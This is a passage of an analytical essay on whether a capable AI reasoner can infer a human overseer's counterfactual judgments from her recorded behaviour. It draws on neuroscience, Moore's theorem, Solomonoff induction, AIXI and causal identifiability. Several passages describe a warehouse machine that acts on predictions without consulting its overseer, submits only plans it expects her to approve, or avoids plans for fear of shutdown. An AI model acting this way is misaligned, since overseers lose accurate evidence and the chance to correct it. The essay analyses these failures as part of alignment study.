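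Zheng and Meister also call the synapse total a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. They get a lower figure by adding up the information a brain could get from genes and experience. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases, each worth two bits, so genes supply at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total is less than 5 gigabytes, three or four times the size of the fifty-year record of behaviour.

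If they are right, the gap of 45,000 shrinks to almost nothing. But their argument covers only what comes from genes and perception, and some of a brain's wiring comes from accidents of growth. Many of those accidents may make no difference to what a person does, though some might. Even if a short description exists, it may be impossible to work it out from behaviour. For example, you can't tell from the digits alone whether someone reciting a thousand digits of π has memorised them or is calculating them.

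The estimate supports the conclusion that nobody could work out the strength of every synapse in the overseer's brain by watching her, unless other knowledge had already ruled out nearly all the possibilities. But predicting what she would say about the chute may not require that much detail, so the estimate doesn't refute the argument that ordinary behaviour is enough.

### Recovering a brain and recovering a policy

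In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, all written in advance by its programmers. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Anyone typing to the machine would take it for an intelligent person. Block argued that it isn't intelligent, because it only looks up its replies, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

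Suppose someone fills such a table with the overseer's own response probabilities for every possible history of inputs. The machine then has her complete policy, although nothing inside it resembles her brain. A reasoner who obtained the table could predict her answer to any question without knowing anything about her neurons. An exact physical model of her brain would give the same predictions, but it would also include a lot of detail that the warehouse machine doesn't need. Details of her brain that don't affect her policy matter only for some retrospective questions, like those about the two people with the hidden coin.

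In one respect the table is harder to learn than the brain, because nothing in the table connects one entry with another. Her answer about a full box can't be used to work out the entry for a slightly larger one. Since she lives through only one history, nearly all of the table would stay blank.

Her brain can't be a table like that. If she could hear any of a thousand sentences at each turn, thirty turns of conversation would need 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Her brain has to produce her answers with 10¹⁴ synapses, so the same synapses help determine what she says in a vast number of situations. That is why her answer about one box is evidence about her answer about the next. So even a reasoner that is only trying to work out her policy has to know something about the kind of mechanism that produces it.

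### What people have in common

General knowledge of people and brains can supply much of this, as it did for the remark about the boxes. The reasoner only has to learn from the overseer where she falls among the possible people, not how people understand speech or get tired. Singling out one person from the eight billion alive takes 33 bits, or a little over three seconds of behaviour at 10 bits a second.

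That is far too optimistic, since nobody has a complete file on every living person and most of what she does is what anyone would do. Suppose, less favourably, that people differ in a thousand ways that affect their judgments, and that the reasoner needs five bits to place her on each. It then needs 5,000 bits about her. If only one bit in a thousand of her behaviour reveals anything new about those differences, she has to produce five million bits, which would take about nine days of 16 hours. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the number of synapses may be the wrong thing to compare with. How much people differ and how often the differences show in their behaviour matter more.

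Some of what determines her answers doesn't fit on any general scale. Perhaps, after a carton hit a driver last spring, she promised him that nobody would use the chute again. The reasoner can infer from general knowledge that people mostly keep such promises, but not that she made this one. If she hasn't mentioned the promise or visibly acted on it since the recordings began, the reasoner won't know about it and may make a wrong prediction about the chute, even though it understands her character very well.

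A study of mouse vision shows how much shared structure can reduce the data needed from one individual. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes what the eyes see, while awake mice watched videos. They used more than 900 minutes of recordings, from about 66,000 cells in eight mice, to train an artificial neural network's core, which was meant to capture what the mice's visual systems had in common.

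For each of four new mice, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that vary between animals. These parts account for the mouse's view of the screen, the effects of running and pupil size, and how the core's output maps to each recorded cell's activity. For comparison, they also trained complete models on each new mouse's data alone. They scored both kinds of model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the cells' activity.

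On videos that the new mice had not seen during training, the models with a shared core passed a median score of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, while the individual models needed more than an hour. All the training used natural videos, but the shared core, which drew on data from other mice, also improved predictions for still images, flashing dots, moving dots, noise patterns and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the models with a shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of video recordings, while the individual models again needed more than an hour.

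The predictions were still far from complete, since a model that scores 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Predictions of some properties of single cells were much more accurate. Many cells respond most to lines at a particular angle, and for the most strongly selective 11%, the median difference between the preferred angles of the modelled and real cells was only 4 degrees.

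Wang and colleagues also found that the model contained some information about anatomy, although they had trained it without any. They used what it had learned about each cell's responses to predict which of eleven anatomical types the cell belonged to. They were right 32% of the time on average across the types, compared with 9% by chance. A cell's physical structure can therefore be partly inferred from its responses, but not nearly well enough to reconstruct the cell.

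The experiment differs greatly from the warehouse case, because the mice were looking at a screen with no decision to make, and the researchers recorded from inside their brains, which a warehouse camera can't do. It still supports the idea that a reasoner can learn most of a complicated mechanism from other individuals and then fit it to a new individual with little data. It is unknown whether this works as well for the parts of a human brain that weigh up a plan as it does for the early stages of mouse vision.

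One task in *BrainWideBench* (2026), a test for models of this kind by Andre, Mahato and colleagues, is to work out a mouse's choice from a second of its brain activity. The test uses more than 600 hours of recordings from 276 brain regions in 139 mice, which had to respond to patterns that appeared at different places on a screen and were sometimes hard to see. Models can train on 126 of the mice before being tested on the other 13. For each session with a new mouse, the standard procedure uses the first 40% of trials to fit the model, the next 20% to check the fit and the last 40% to test it.

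Models trained on many animals did better than the same kind of model trained on one session. But the gains depended heavily on how closely the training resembled the task, and no method did well on every task. The recordings also come from the same trials in which the mice made their choices. To predict what a mouse would choose in a trial that never took place, a reasoner would first have to predict its brain activity, and the same problem arises with a person's choice. Predictors trained directly on records of human choices avoid this problem because they don't use brain activity.

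### Watching and choosing

A reasoner that can choose what a person sees and hears will usually learn faster than one that has to wait for situations to arise. In Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister use to introduce their estimate, each well-designed question halves the possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one thing from about a million. Suppose the machine has a million candidate models of the overseer, each of which predicts a definite answer in every situation. A question that splits them evenly yields one bit. In a routine situation where 999 out of every thousand candidates predict the same response, her response yields about 0.011 bits on average. The machine would need about 1,750 such situations to learn as much as it could from twenty questions that split the candidates evenly.

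Even that assumes that each routine situation tests something new, and a day without fires never tests how she would respond to one. Engineers face this problem in system identification, where they build a model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. They require the inputs to be "persistently exciting", meaning varied enough to exercise every part of the system the model describes.

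To see why, let u(t) be the noise in the warehouse during hour t, and suppose that the overseer's irritation depends on the noise of the previous two hours:

y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2).

If the noise level is always 1, her irritation is always b₁ + b₂. The recordings, however long, can't distinguish a woman who reacts mainly to the last hour (b₁ = 0.7, b₂ = 0.3) from one in whom the effect is delayed (b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.8), because both have an irritation of 1 while the noise lasts. But after one quiet hour it would fall to 0.3 in the first woman and 0.8 in the second, so a recording that included that hour would distinguish them.

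In this example, enough data will determine both coefficients if a two-by-two matrix has an inverse, where the entry in row i and column j is the average of u(t−i) × u(t−j). Under constant noise every entry is 1, so the determinant is 0 and the matrix has no inverse. If the noise is instead 0 or 1 at random each hour, with equal probability, the diagonal entries are 1/2, the other two are 1/4 and the determinant is 3/16, so the data can separate the two coefficients. Engineers can check this condition directly for a linear system like this one. A brain is very far from linear, and nobody has a comparable list of the inputs that would exercise every part of it.

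A watcher also has to allow for the overseer choosing many of her own inputs. If she goes to her quiet office whenever she is already in a bad temper, quiet and bad temper will occur together in the recordings, and a careless watcher will conclude that quiet annoys her. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by deciding at random when the warehouse falls quiet. The engineer avoided the same kind of mistake by wiring the warning light permanently on.

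For some artificial systems, choosing the inputs can reveal almost the whole mechanism. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that someone who sees only a network's outputs can often recover its architecture and all its internal numbers. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input changes gradually, the output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which bends the line. Their algorithm chooses inputs to find these bends, maps the boundaries along which they occur, and works out the weights between units from where the boundaries cross. The method succeeded on both trained and untrained networks.

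For example, a network with a single unit might output v × max(0, wx + b), with w = 2, b = −4 and v = 3. The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An experimenter who tries inputs on both sides of 2 will find the bend and the slope, but someone who only ever sees inputs below 2 will record only zeros and cannot tell whether the output later rises, falls or stays flat.

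Even with every input available, the experimenter can't recover the three numbers exactly, because w = 6, b = −12 and v = 1 give the same output everywhere as the original values. Rolnick and Körding's result allows for such equivalent networks, which don't affect prediction because they have the same policy. The recovery also depends on a technical condition, roughly that different combinations of active units give different straight pieces. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) reports no simple way to check this condition, even with the weights.

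The result shows that outputs alone can be enough, but the conditions were much better than they could be with a person. The network always gives the same answer to the same input, and questioning doesn't change it, whereas a person learns and gets tired. Most importantly, the experimenter knows from the start that the network consists of these simple units. Without knowing this, the experimenter couldn't rule out a lookup table like Block's, and would have to ask every possible question to learn all the answers.

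Neuroscientists have come closer to this with fruit flies, by interfering with the brain itself. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), researchers silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and recorded how their courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network, with units corresponding to the neuron types, on the behaviour but not on any recordings of neural activity. When they later measured the responses of five of the neuron types in flies watching artificial patterns, the network's predictions largely matched them.

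Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to inferring what happens inside a brain from behaviour. It worked because the researchers could switch off one type of neuron at a time and see what difference it made. Recordings of intact flies would not have separated the types this way, and the machine has only recordings of an intact overseer. The study also predicted how neurons respond to patterns, a much simpler process than deciding whether to approve a plan.

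### Starting from the wiring

Suppose the machine had a complete wiring diagram of her brain, or connectome, from another source. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how much such a diagram would determine about neural activity. They simulated pairs of networks. One, the teacher, stands for a real brain. The other, the student, has the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties, because a wiring diagram doesn't reveal those. The student learns to reproduce what the teacher does.

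Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student network with the same wiring as a teacher network could often do the teacher's task correctly with different internal activity. A reasoner could therefore have the full wiring diagram and a perfect match on a task and still be wrong about what most of the neurons are doing. They also found that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to bring the rest of the student's activity into line with the teacher's, and their theory indicates which neurons are most worth recording. A reasoner allowed to record neurons might therefore need far fewer measurements than the number of neurons suggests. But both networks were simulated, the student had the correct wiring from the start, and nobody has a full wiring diagram of a human brain.

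Researchers have predicted neural activity in the fly's visual system well by combining its wiring with knowledge of what the circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model network from the fly's wiring diagram and adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect visual motion. They report that its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They add that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as is usual in real brains, which helps to explain why the predictions were better than Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result might suggest. Researchers can also state the task of motion detection exactly, whereas nobody can state what the overseer's brain is for precisely enough to set the unknown properties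 of a model of it.

General knowledge of brains seems to help most when a model has to predict something its recordings don't cover. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests how well models predict the effects of switching neurons on or off with light. It compares a standard artificial network with versions that include known features of the brain, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells connected in realistic patterns. Some of these features improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in mice. Here too, the predictions covered the immediate effects of an intervention on a circuit, over a much shorter time than a person takes to think about a question.

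Work on whole nervous systems has begun with small animals. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulates the brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly from their wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) uses the full wiring diagram of a fly larva to test which details matter. In that model, the overall size of the response depends on how many connections each neuron has and how strong they are. The exact wiring determines where an input goes and shapes activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. A rough model of a brain might therefore get some things right and others wrong. For example, it might predict how loudly the overseer reacts when a carton falls but miss her verdict on the chute, which may depend on exactly which memories the question brings up.

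## Why models that agree on actual behaviour can disagree elsewhere

Behaviour and general knowledge of brains can rule out many candidate models of a person, but they will usually leave more than one. The argument that ordinary behaviour is enough can still hold if the remaining models make the same prediction about the case in question, but a record of actual behaviour doesn't guarantee that they will.

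Let f and g be two models of the overseer that take a history and return the probability that she vetoes a plan. They return the same probability for every history she has lived through. They disagree about one other history, in which the fire alarm goes off while the machine is lifting a pallet and the machine asks whether it may finish. For that history, f returns 0.01 and g returns 0.99. Observing her on ordinary days, however many, doesn't change the odds between f and g, just as it doesn't help detect the faulty brain model that goes wrong only in a fire.

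Unlike the two people with the hidden coin, f and g have different policies. A single fire drill would show which model is right, and the only obstacle is that nobody holds one.

### Moore's theorem

The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that this happens with every black box, a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inside is hidden. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to some state and leads to an output, and the machine table lists all the possible transitions. As *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) states the theorem, finite observations of a black box are not enough to determine its machine table.

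For any finite record, one can construct a larger machine that reproduces the record and then does something else. Suppose an overseer has approved all of the first thousand plans. A machine with one state that approves everything fits this record. So does a machine with 1,001 states that counts the plans, approves the first thousand and vetoes the rest. Another machine starts to veto one plan later, and so on without end. *Building the Observer into the System* concludes that the next output of any black box can be a complete surprise.

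Every surprise of this kind costs the rival machine some extra states, so a known limit on the number of states changes the result. A machine with only one state has no memory, and an experimenter who tries each kind of input once has learned everything about it. With a limit of n states and a fixed list of inputs and outputs, there are only finitely many possible tables. Moore showed that a finite experiment can then pick out the right one, up to differences that never affect the output, as long as the machine can get from any of its states to any other. (Without that condition, an early input might push it into a corner that it can't leave, and the experimenter would never see the rest.)

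The experiment can still be impractically long. A keypad lock that opens whenever the last six digits pressed match its code needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to six. An experimenter who knows all of this except the code may need about a million key presses to open it, since the shortest sequence that contains every six-digit code has 1,000,005 digits. Adding a seventh digit to the code adds one state to the lock but multiplies the number of key presses by about ten.

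Finding the machine's current state is far easier for someone who already has the table. Moore proved that if all n states behave differently from one another, n(n−1)/2 inputs are enough to establish which state the machine ends up in, so a ten-state machine needs at most 45.

A brain presumably also has a limited number of possible states, but if its synaptic strengths hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, they alone allow up to 2 to the power 5 × 10¹⁴ settings. Moore's experiment, though finite, would outlast the universe. It also assumes an experimenter who chooses the inputs, whereas a camera in the warehouse only records the inputs that happen to occur. The reasoner therefore needs some basis for preferring one of the machines that fit the record over another, usually simplicity.

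### What a simplicity prior guarantees

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of artificial intelligence, designed an ideal predictor based on a simplicity prior. It considers every model that a computer program can express, gives a model whose program is n bits long a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. It is still the natural stand-in for a "sufficiently capable reasoner", and Solomonoff proved a bound on its errors.

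Let q_t be the true probability that the overseer vetoes the plan at step t, given everything so far, and let p_t be the probability that the predictor gives. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes her true probabilities. Then

Σ_t E[(p_t − q_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K,

where the sum runs over all steps, however many there are, and E is the average over the responses that she might really give.

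The bound holds because the true program is on the predictor's list. Its weight is at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor gives any record at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true program gives it. Over a whole lifetime, the predictor's total log loss is therefore, on average, at most K bits more than the true program's. Every error adds to this difference, and larger errors add more.

If the reasoner still has 5,000 bits to learn about the overseer (an invented figure), its squared errors add up to at most 1,733. Over ten million yes-or-no responses, the average squared error is then below 0.00018, which means a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. Few results in learning theory give such a strong guarantee from such weak assumptions.

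But every term in the sum belongs to a step that takes place, and the average covers only her possible responses to the inputs that reach her. A fire that never breaks out contributes nothing to the sum, so the inequality would still hold if the predictor were wrong about every such fire. The inequality also permits serious errors about rare events that do occur. A confident and completely mistaken prediction about one emergency adds 1 to a total that can be as high as 1,733.

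What the simplicity prior does with an unseen situation becomes clear from the two models of the overseer. Let g be the program f with an extra clause, such as "if the fire alarm rings, reverse the answer", and let the clause take k bits. The prior then gives g a weight of 2⁻ᵏ relative to f. Until an alarm rings, both models give the record D the same probability, so that

P(g | D) / P(f | D) = 2⁻ᵏ × P(D | g) / P(D | f) = 2⁻ᵏ.

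If the clause takes 20 bits, g has about a millionth of f's weight now, and fifty years of recordings will not change that ratio.

This is reasonable for most clauses that anyone could invent. The alarm has never rung in the overseer's presence, but that is no reason to expect her to start singing if it does. The simplicity prior gives a definite answer where Moore's theorem leaves every possibility open, and that answer is right if she has no hidden peculiarity.

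But people do have peculiarities. If the overseer did make her promise about the chute, her true policy contains a clause that doesn't affect what she does in an ordinary week. If that clause takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of the true model, g, stay at about a millionth until the subject comes up. The bound still holds, because the reasoner will learn quickly once it does. If f gives her objection a probability of 1% and g gives it 99%, each objection multiplies the odds in favour of g by 99. Three objections bring the models roughly level, and a fourth puts g about ninety times ahead. A machine that acts on its predictions without consulting her never hears an objection, so it doesn't make this correction.

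A better prior would weight clauses by how common they are among people rather than by their length. Perhaps one supervisor in fifty has a private reason to object to a chute. The reasoner should then put the chance of such an objection at 2% or more, which is far more than a millionth and may be enough to make a careful machine ask.

The length of a clause also depends on the programming language. Translating programs from one language into another changes their lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually dismiss this number because enough data will outweigh it, but a situation that never occurs provides no data. In a language with a one-bit instruction for reversing answers during fires, g would always have half of f's weight, and no observation of an ordinary day could show which language was the better choice.

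### Values of actions that nobody takes

The same limit appears in the theory of agents that learn by acting, and there it can perpetuate itself. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an ideal agent, AIXI, which weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The value of a policy, written V, is the reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy from now on. Let μ be the true environment, ξ the agent's weighted mixture of possible environments and h_t the history up to time t. If the agent follows policy π, then with probability 1

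V(π, ξ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t) → 0 as t grows.

So the agent learns the value of the policy that produced its history, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it learns the value of policies it doesn't follow.

An agent can stay ignorant by maximising expected reward. The warehouse machine earns 0.5 points a day as long as it proposes to carry the cartons one at a time. It gives equal probability to two views of what would happen if it proposed the chute. On one view, the overseer would be delighted and the machine would earn 0.9 points a day from then on. On the other, she would switch it off for good and it would earn nothing. The expected reward from proposing the chute is therefore 0.45 points a day, which is less than 0.5, so the machine keeps carrying cartons one at a time. Because its record never includes a proposal about the chute, the two views stay equally probable and it makes the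 same choice every day.

Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI can stop exploring in this way and never find a better course of action. Jan Leike and Hutter later constructed priors that lock the agent into almost any computable policy, provided the policy keeps earning some reward. Such a prior gives a large weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never learns that its actual world doesn't work this way.

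A machine's caution shapes the evidence it gets about its overseer. If it shows her only the plans it expects her to approve, its record will fill with approvals and its predictions will look very accurate. If it wrongly predicts that she would veto a plan, the mistake will go uncorrected because it never submits that plan.

### Laws and initial conditions

Perhaps the models disagree only because records are too short. Would a complete history of everything that ever happens also settle what would have happened in other circumstances? Three alignment researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong, argued about this in an exchange that began with a different problem, how to separate a person's goals from the way they pursue them. Armstrong held that a preference for simpler explanations cannot separate the two. Kokotajlo answered that if this reasoning were sound, the same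 preference would fail in physics too.

Physicists account for a history E by splitting it into initial conditions C and laws L, so that running the laws on the conditions gives L(C) = E. Other splits give the same history. The conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E happens, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. All these splits are equally correct about everything that occurs, but they disagree about what would have happened if, for example, somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Answering that question requires changing the conditions and running the same laws again. If the only law is that E happens, the result is still E whatever the conditions, which implies that posting the codes would have done no harm.

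A toy universe runs through the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, then repeats. One law that produces this history is "double the number and subtract 11 if the result is above 10". Another is "ignore the starting number and print this list". If the universe had started at 3, the doubling law would give 3, 6, 1, 2, and the printing law would give 1, 2, 4, 8. Both laws fit the complete history, so the history alone doesn't determine which answer is right.

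Kokotajlo argued that simplicity favours the true split between laws and conditions because the artificial splits depend on it. A law stating that E happens has to specify E somehow. If the shortest way to do that is to run the true laws on the true conditions, the artificial law contains both of them and some extra description. It is therefore slightly longer, and a search that starts from the shortest descriptions will find the true pair first. Shah objected that many splits have nearly the same length, so the correct one would be the shortest only by luck. Kokotajlo replied that adding a twist to a theory always makes it a little longer, and that if such twists made simplicity unusable as a criterion here, they would do so everywhere in science.

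Shah argued that answering counterfactual questions requires a split, but predicting the future does not, because any model that reproduces the history and continues it correctly is enough. He thought a split chosen purely for brevity and fit would probably answer counterfactual questions badly. If it did answer them well, he would attribute that to physics really running on a simple law that stays the same whatever the starting state. He found Kokotajlo's argument appealing for physics with unlimited data, but not with finite data.

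Armstrong thought the comparison with physics was wrong from the start, because physicists try to predict what happens in hypothetical worlds as well as this one. In his view, that corresponds to working out a person's whole policy, including the responses she never gives. If only one feasible combination of laws and conditions could generate E, a reasoner could infer that combination from E and derive all the counterfactuals from it. If several could, choosing between them would take additional information. Kokotajlo answered that the artificial splits prove there are always several. A reasoner would then need some assumption from outside the history to rule out the others as infeasible.

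Suppose that in the toy universe the next number depends only on the present one, in the same way every time. This rules out the printing law, which would turn a starting 3 into 1 but turns a 3 in the middle of the list into 6. The history then contains ten separate tests of the law, one for each number from 1 to 10, so it determines what would have happened from any of those starting points. It doesn't determine what follows a 0, which never occurs. Doubling would keep it at 0 for ever, but a law that turned 0 into 7 would fit the history just as well.

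Another participant in the exchange similarly argued that, in real physics, laws turn earlier events into later ones, so a single history contains a vast number of examples of the laws at work. This also helps explain why simplicity has served physicists so well. A law that applies everywhere shortens the description of the whole history, so searching for short descriptions tends to find such laws. Shah's condition and Kokotajlo's method then lead to the same result, though this is because the world is regular.

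Kokotajlo suspected that judging models by length alone would eventually fail. A universe with fairly simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write a person's policy across their sky. A program that runs that universe until the writing appears, then reads it, could be shorter than any description of the person's brain. It would take an extremely long time to run, so he suggested that a prior for finite minds should penalise computing time as well as length. He didn't claim to know whether that would be enough, and Shah felt no better about it than about the ordinary simplicity prior.

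How much of this applies to the overseer depends on the kind of model. In a physical model, the laws are those that govern her nerve cells, and the initial conditions include the state of her brain this morning. These laws are about as invariant as any in science. A channel in a nerve cell's wall opens according to the same physics whether she is signing for a delivery or running from a fire, and scientists have tested that physics in many cells other than hers. A physical model can therefore apply the laws to situations in which nobody has seen her. A behavioural model has no comparable law. "She vetoes whatever leaves the machine's grip" is a pattern in forty cases, and nothing guarantees that it will hold when circumstances change.

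But the laws of physics don't specify the initial conditions. The promise to the driver is stored somewhere in the connections between her nerve cells, and two brains that differ only in that promise obey the same laws. Someone who knew the laws perfectly could therefore still end up with f when the truth is g. Because the laws are invariant, her neurons will follow the same rules during a fire, but the recordings may not have shown the connections that would determine what she does in one.

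### A wrong model that predicts well

So far, the true model has always been among the candidates. In practice, reasoners work with a restricted family of models that may not contain the process that produced the data. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why a model misspecified in this way can do more harm than its good predictions suggest.

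His basic example is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Suppose the overseer's unease about a stack of pallets equals the square of its height in metres, but a modeller assumes a straight line. If the recorded heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the best line is "height minus one sixth", which accounts for about 94% of the variation in her unease. For a 3-metre stack, this line predicts an unease of 2.8, but the true figure is 9. If the recorded heights had ranged from 2 to 3 metres instead, the best line would have been five times as steep and would have predicted an unease of about −6 for an empty floor.

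More recordings from the same range don't correct this error. Steinhardt distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits noise as if it were a pattern. A misspecified model goes wrong however much data it has, because no single line is right for all circumstances.

The error is harder to notice when the model contains a hidden quantity with a familiar name, such as "preference", that may not describe it accurately. Economists, for example, may explain which drinks people buy by inferring how much each person values each drink. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data don't include the temperature, Steinhardt expects the inferred values to be wrong in some mixture of ways. The model may attribute the weather's effect to something else in the data that varies with it. Its estimates of everybody's tastes may become less certain, or the values of the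 drinks may move closer together, so that chance can account for the changing choices.

Such a model can predict sales well as long as conditions stay the same. If a shop always cuts the price of lemonade in July, a model that omits temperature will attribute the July sales to the price, and each new July will appear to confirm this. It will badly overestimate the effect of the same price cut in January. In the warehouse, the overseer may approve more plans after four o'clock because a strict manager goes home then. A model that includes the time but not the manager's movements will predict her afternoon approvals well, but it will attribute the change to the time of day and be wrong when the manager stays late.

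One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable system wouldn't keep fitting a straight line to obviously curved data, but would try other shapes until one fitted. This answers the stacks example well, because enough recordings of low stacks would reveal the curve. It works less well for a person whose unease follows one rule up to 2 metres and another above that, because recordings of low stacks wouldn't show the change. A second reader wondered whether any model of a human being could be correct without representing every neuron. If none could, every practical model of the overseer is misspecified, and it is more useful to ask where its errors appear.

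Steinhardt proposes judging the value a model assigns to a hidden quantity by whether it leads to good predictions across many situations, including hypothetical ones, not just the one that supplied the data. The model would then have to get right any feature of the person's preferences that would affect their choice in at least one of those situations. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model to meet this standard, since there are usually no data for hypothetical situations.

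### Assumptions that settle the answer

Adding assumptions to the data can sometimes settle questions about counterfactual behaviour that the data alone can't. A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits both the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer for it. Two such models that give different answers are enough to prove that it is not identifiable, and Shpitser and Pearl use this method throughout. They assume that the results of every possible experiment are available, so the remaining difficulty lies in retrospective questions.

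Some retrospective questions turn out to be answerable with no further assumption. The warning light on the overseer's console was on for half the plans, and she vetoed nine in ten of those. Consider the plans for which it stayed off. How many of them would she have vetoed if it had been on? When an engineer wired the light permanently on, she vetoed half of all plans. The plans for which it would have come on anyway account for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of that, and the remaining 0.05 must come from the others. As those make up half of all plans,

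P(Y₁=1 | X=0) = (0.5 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.1.

The answer doesn't depend on how her mind works. Shpitser and Pearl note that this algebra works for any cause with two values.

The calculation no longer gives a single answer when the question also takes her actual verdict into account. Of a hundred plans for which the light stayed off, she vetoed ten, and the calculation shows that she would also have vetoed ten with the light on. These could be the same ten plans, in which case the light would have changed nothing, or they could be ten of the ninety she approved. The data therefore allow the chance that she would have vetoed a plan she actually approved to be anything from 0 to 11%. The answer was exactly 0 when this example first came up only because the reasoner knew that she ignored the light.

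The much weaker assumption that the light never turns a veto into an approval also gives 0. If she vetoed a plan with the light off, she would also have vetoed it with the light on, so the two sets of ten are the same. This assumption is called monotonicity, meaning that the cause pushes in only one direction. It also excludes person B from the hidden coin example, who was contrary half the time.

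Shpitser and Pearl use a diagram of what causes what to give a complete test for which questions experiments can answer. Roughly, a question fails the test if it gives a cause one value in the actual world and another in the imagined world, while the effects in both worlds depend on the same hidden background. The test is their reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, who had argued that researchers should avoid counterfactuals altogether because nobody can test them directly. They answer that researchers have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which ones are testable, and then to ask what assumptions the rest would need.

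They also point out that every counterfactual is identifiable in a linear model. Suppose the overseer's irritation is half the noise level plus a background term for everything else. Yesterday the noise was 4 and her irritation was 5, so the background was 3. If the noise had been 2, her irritation would have been 4. This is the only possible answer, because experiments determine the factor of one half and yesterday's evidence determines the background.

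Two results from 2025 replace linearity with milder assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume rank preservation: people who are similar in the recorded respects would keep the same order if circumstances changed. Suppose the overseer takes 2.5 seconds to answer a question in a quiet warehouse, which is slower than 70% of similar supervisors. In a noisy warehouse, 70% of such supervisors answer within 4 seconds. Under rank preservation, she would have taken 4 seconds in the noisy warehouse. The method needs no equation for how noise affects anyone. It fails if noise makes some supervisors answer more slowly and others more quickly, because their order then changes, and we couldn't detect that change from the two sets of answering times.

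Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give conditions under which all models of a system answer every counterfactual question the same way. Three of these are already known to settle all questions about interventions: the models share the order in which the variables can affect one another, they share the probabilities of everything observed, and each variable has its own background causes, independent of the others'. The fourth is a form of monotonicity. With its other causes held fixed, each variable must always rise, or always fall, as the term representing its background causes rises. The proof requires no experimental data. The models can also have different background terms, as long as the terms of one correspond one to one with those of another. The reasoner can therefore mislabel a person's hidden states and measure them on the wrong scales,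 and still be right about what that person would have done.

Some of these conditions fit a person fairly well. The order of causes is often clear, because a sound reaches the overseer's ear before it can affect her answer. A brain is not linear, but its response to a small enough change, such as slightly more noise than yesterday, may be roughly linear.

The assumption that background causes are independent is much harder to defend. Tiredness affects how well she hears a question, how patiently she considers it and whether she has gone to her quiet office. To keep the background causes independent, a model would need explicit variables for tiredness, hunger, worry and everything else that influences several parts of her behaviour at once. Monotonicity is plausible for some inputs and not for others. A louder alarm will rarely make her less alert, but a more insistent request may persuade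 one person and antagonise another, or do either to the same person on different days. Chen and Du's theorem also deals with continuous quantities, such as the time she takes to answer, whereas a verdict on a plan is a yes or a no.

Chen and Du also require that every combination of values has some chance of appearing in the data. Wu and colleagues likewise need to know how similar people respond in the hypothetical circumstances. We can use these theorems to infer from the overseer's quiet afternoon what she would have done on a noisy one, because someone has recorded noisy afternoons. To infer what she would do in a fire, we would need recordings of fires involving either her or people we have good reason to think she resembles.

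## Where the person ends and the surrounding world begins

Suppose the reasoner now has the exact physical model it lacked, covering the warehouse and everyone in it, including the promise stored in the overseer's synapses. It runs the model forward through the evening and correctly predicts that the machine considers the chute plan at 8:14, that nobody mentions the plan to the overseer, and that she switches off the lights and goes home at 8:20. Because nobody asks her about the plan that evening, the prediction doesn't include what she would say if asked.

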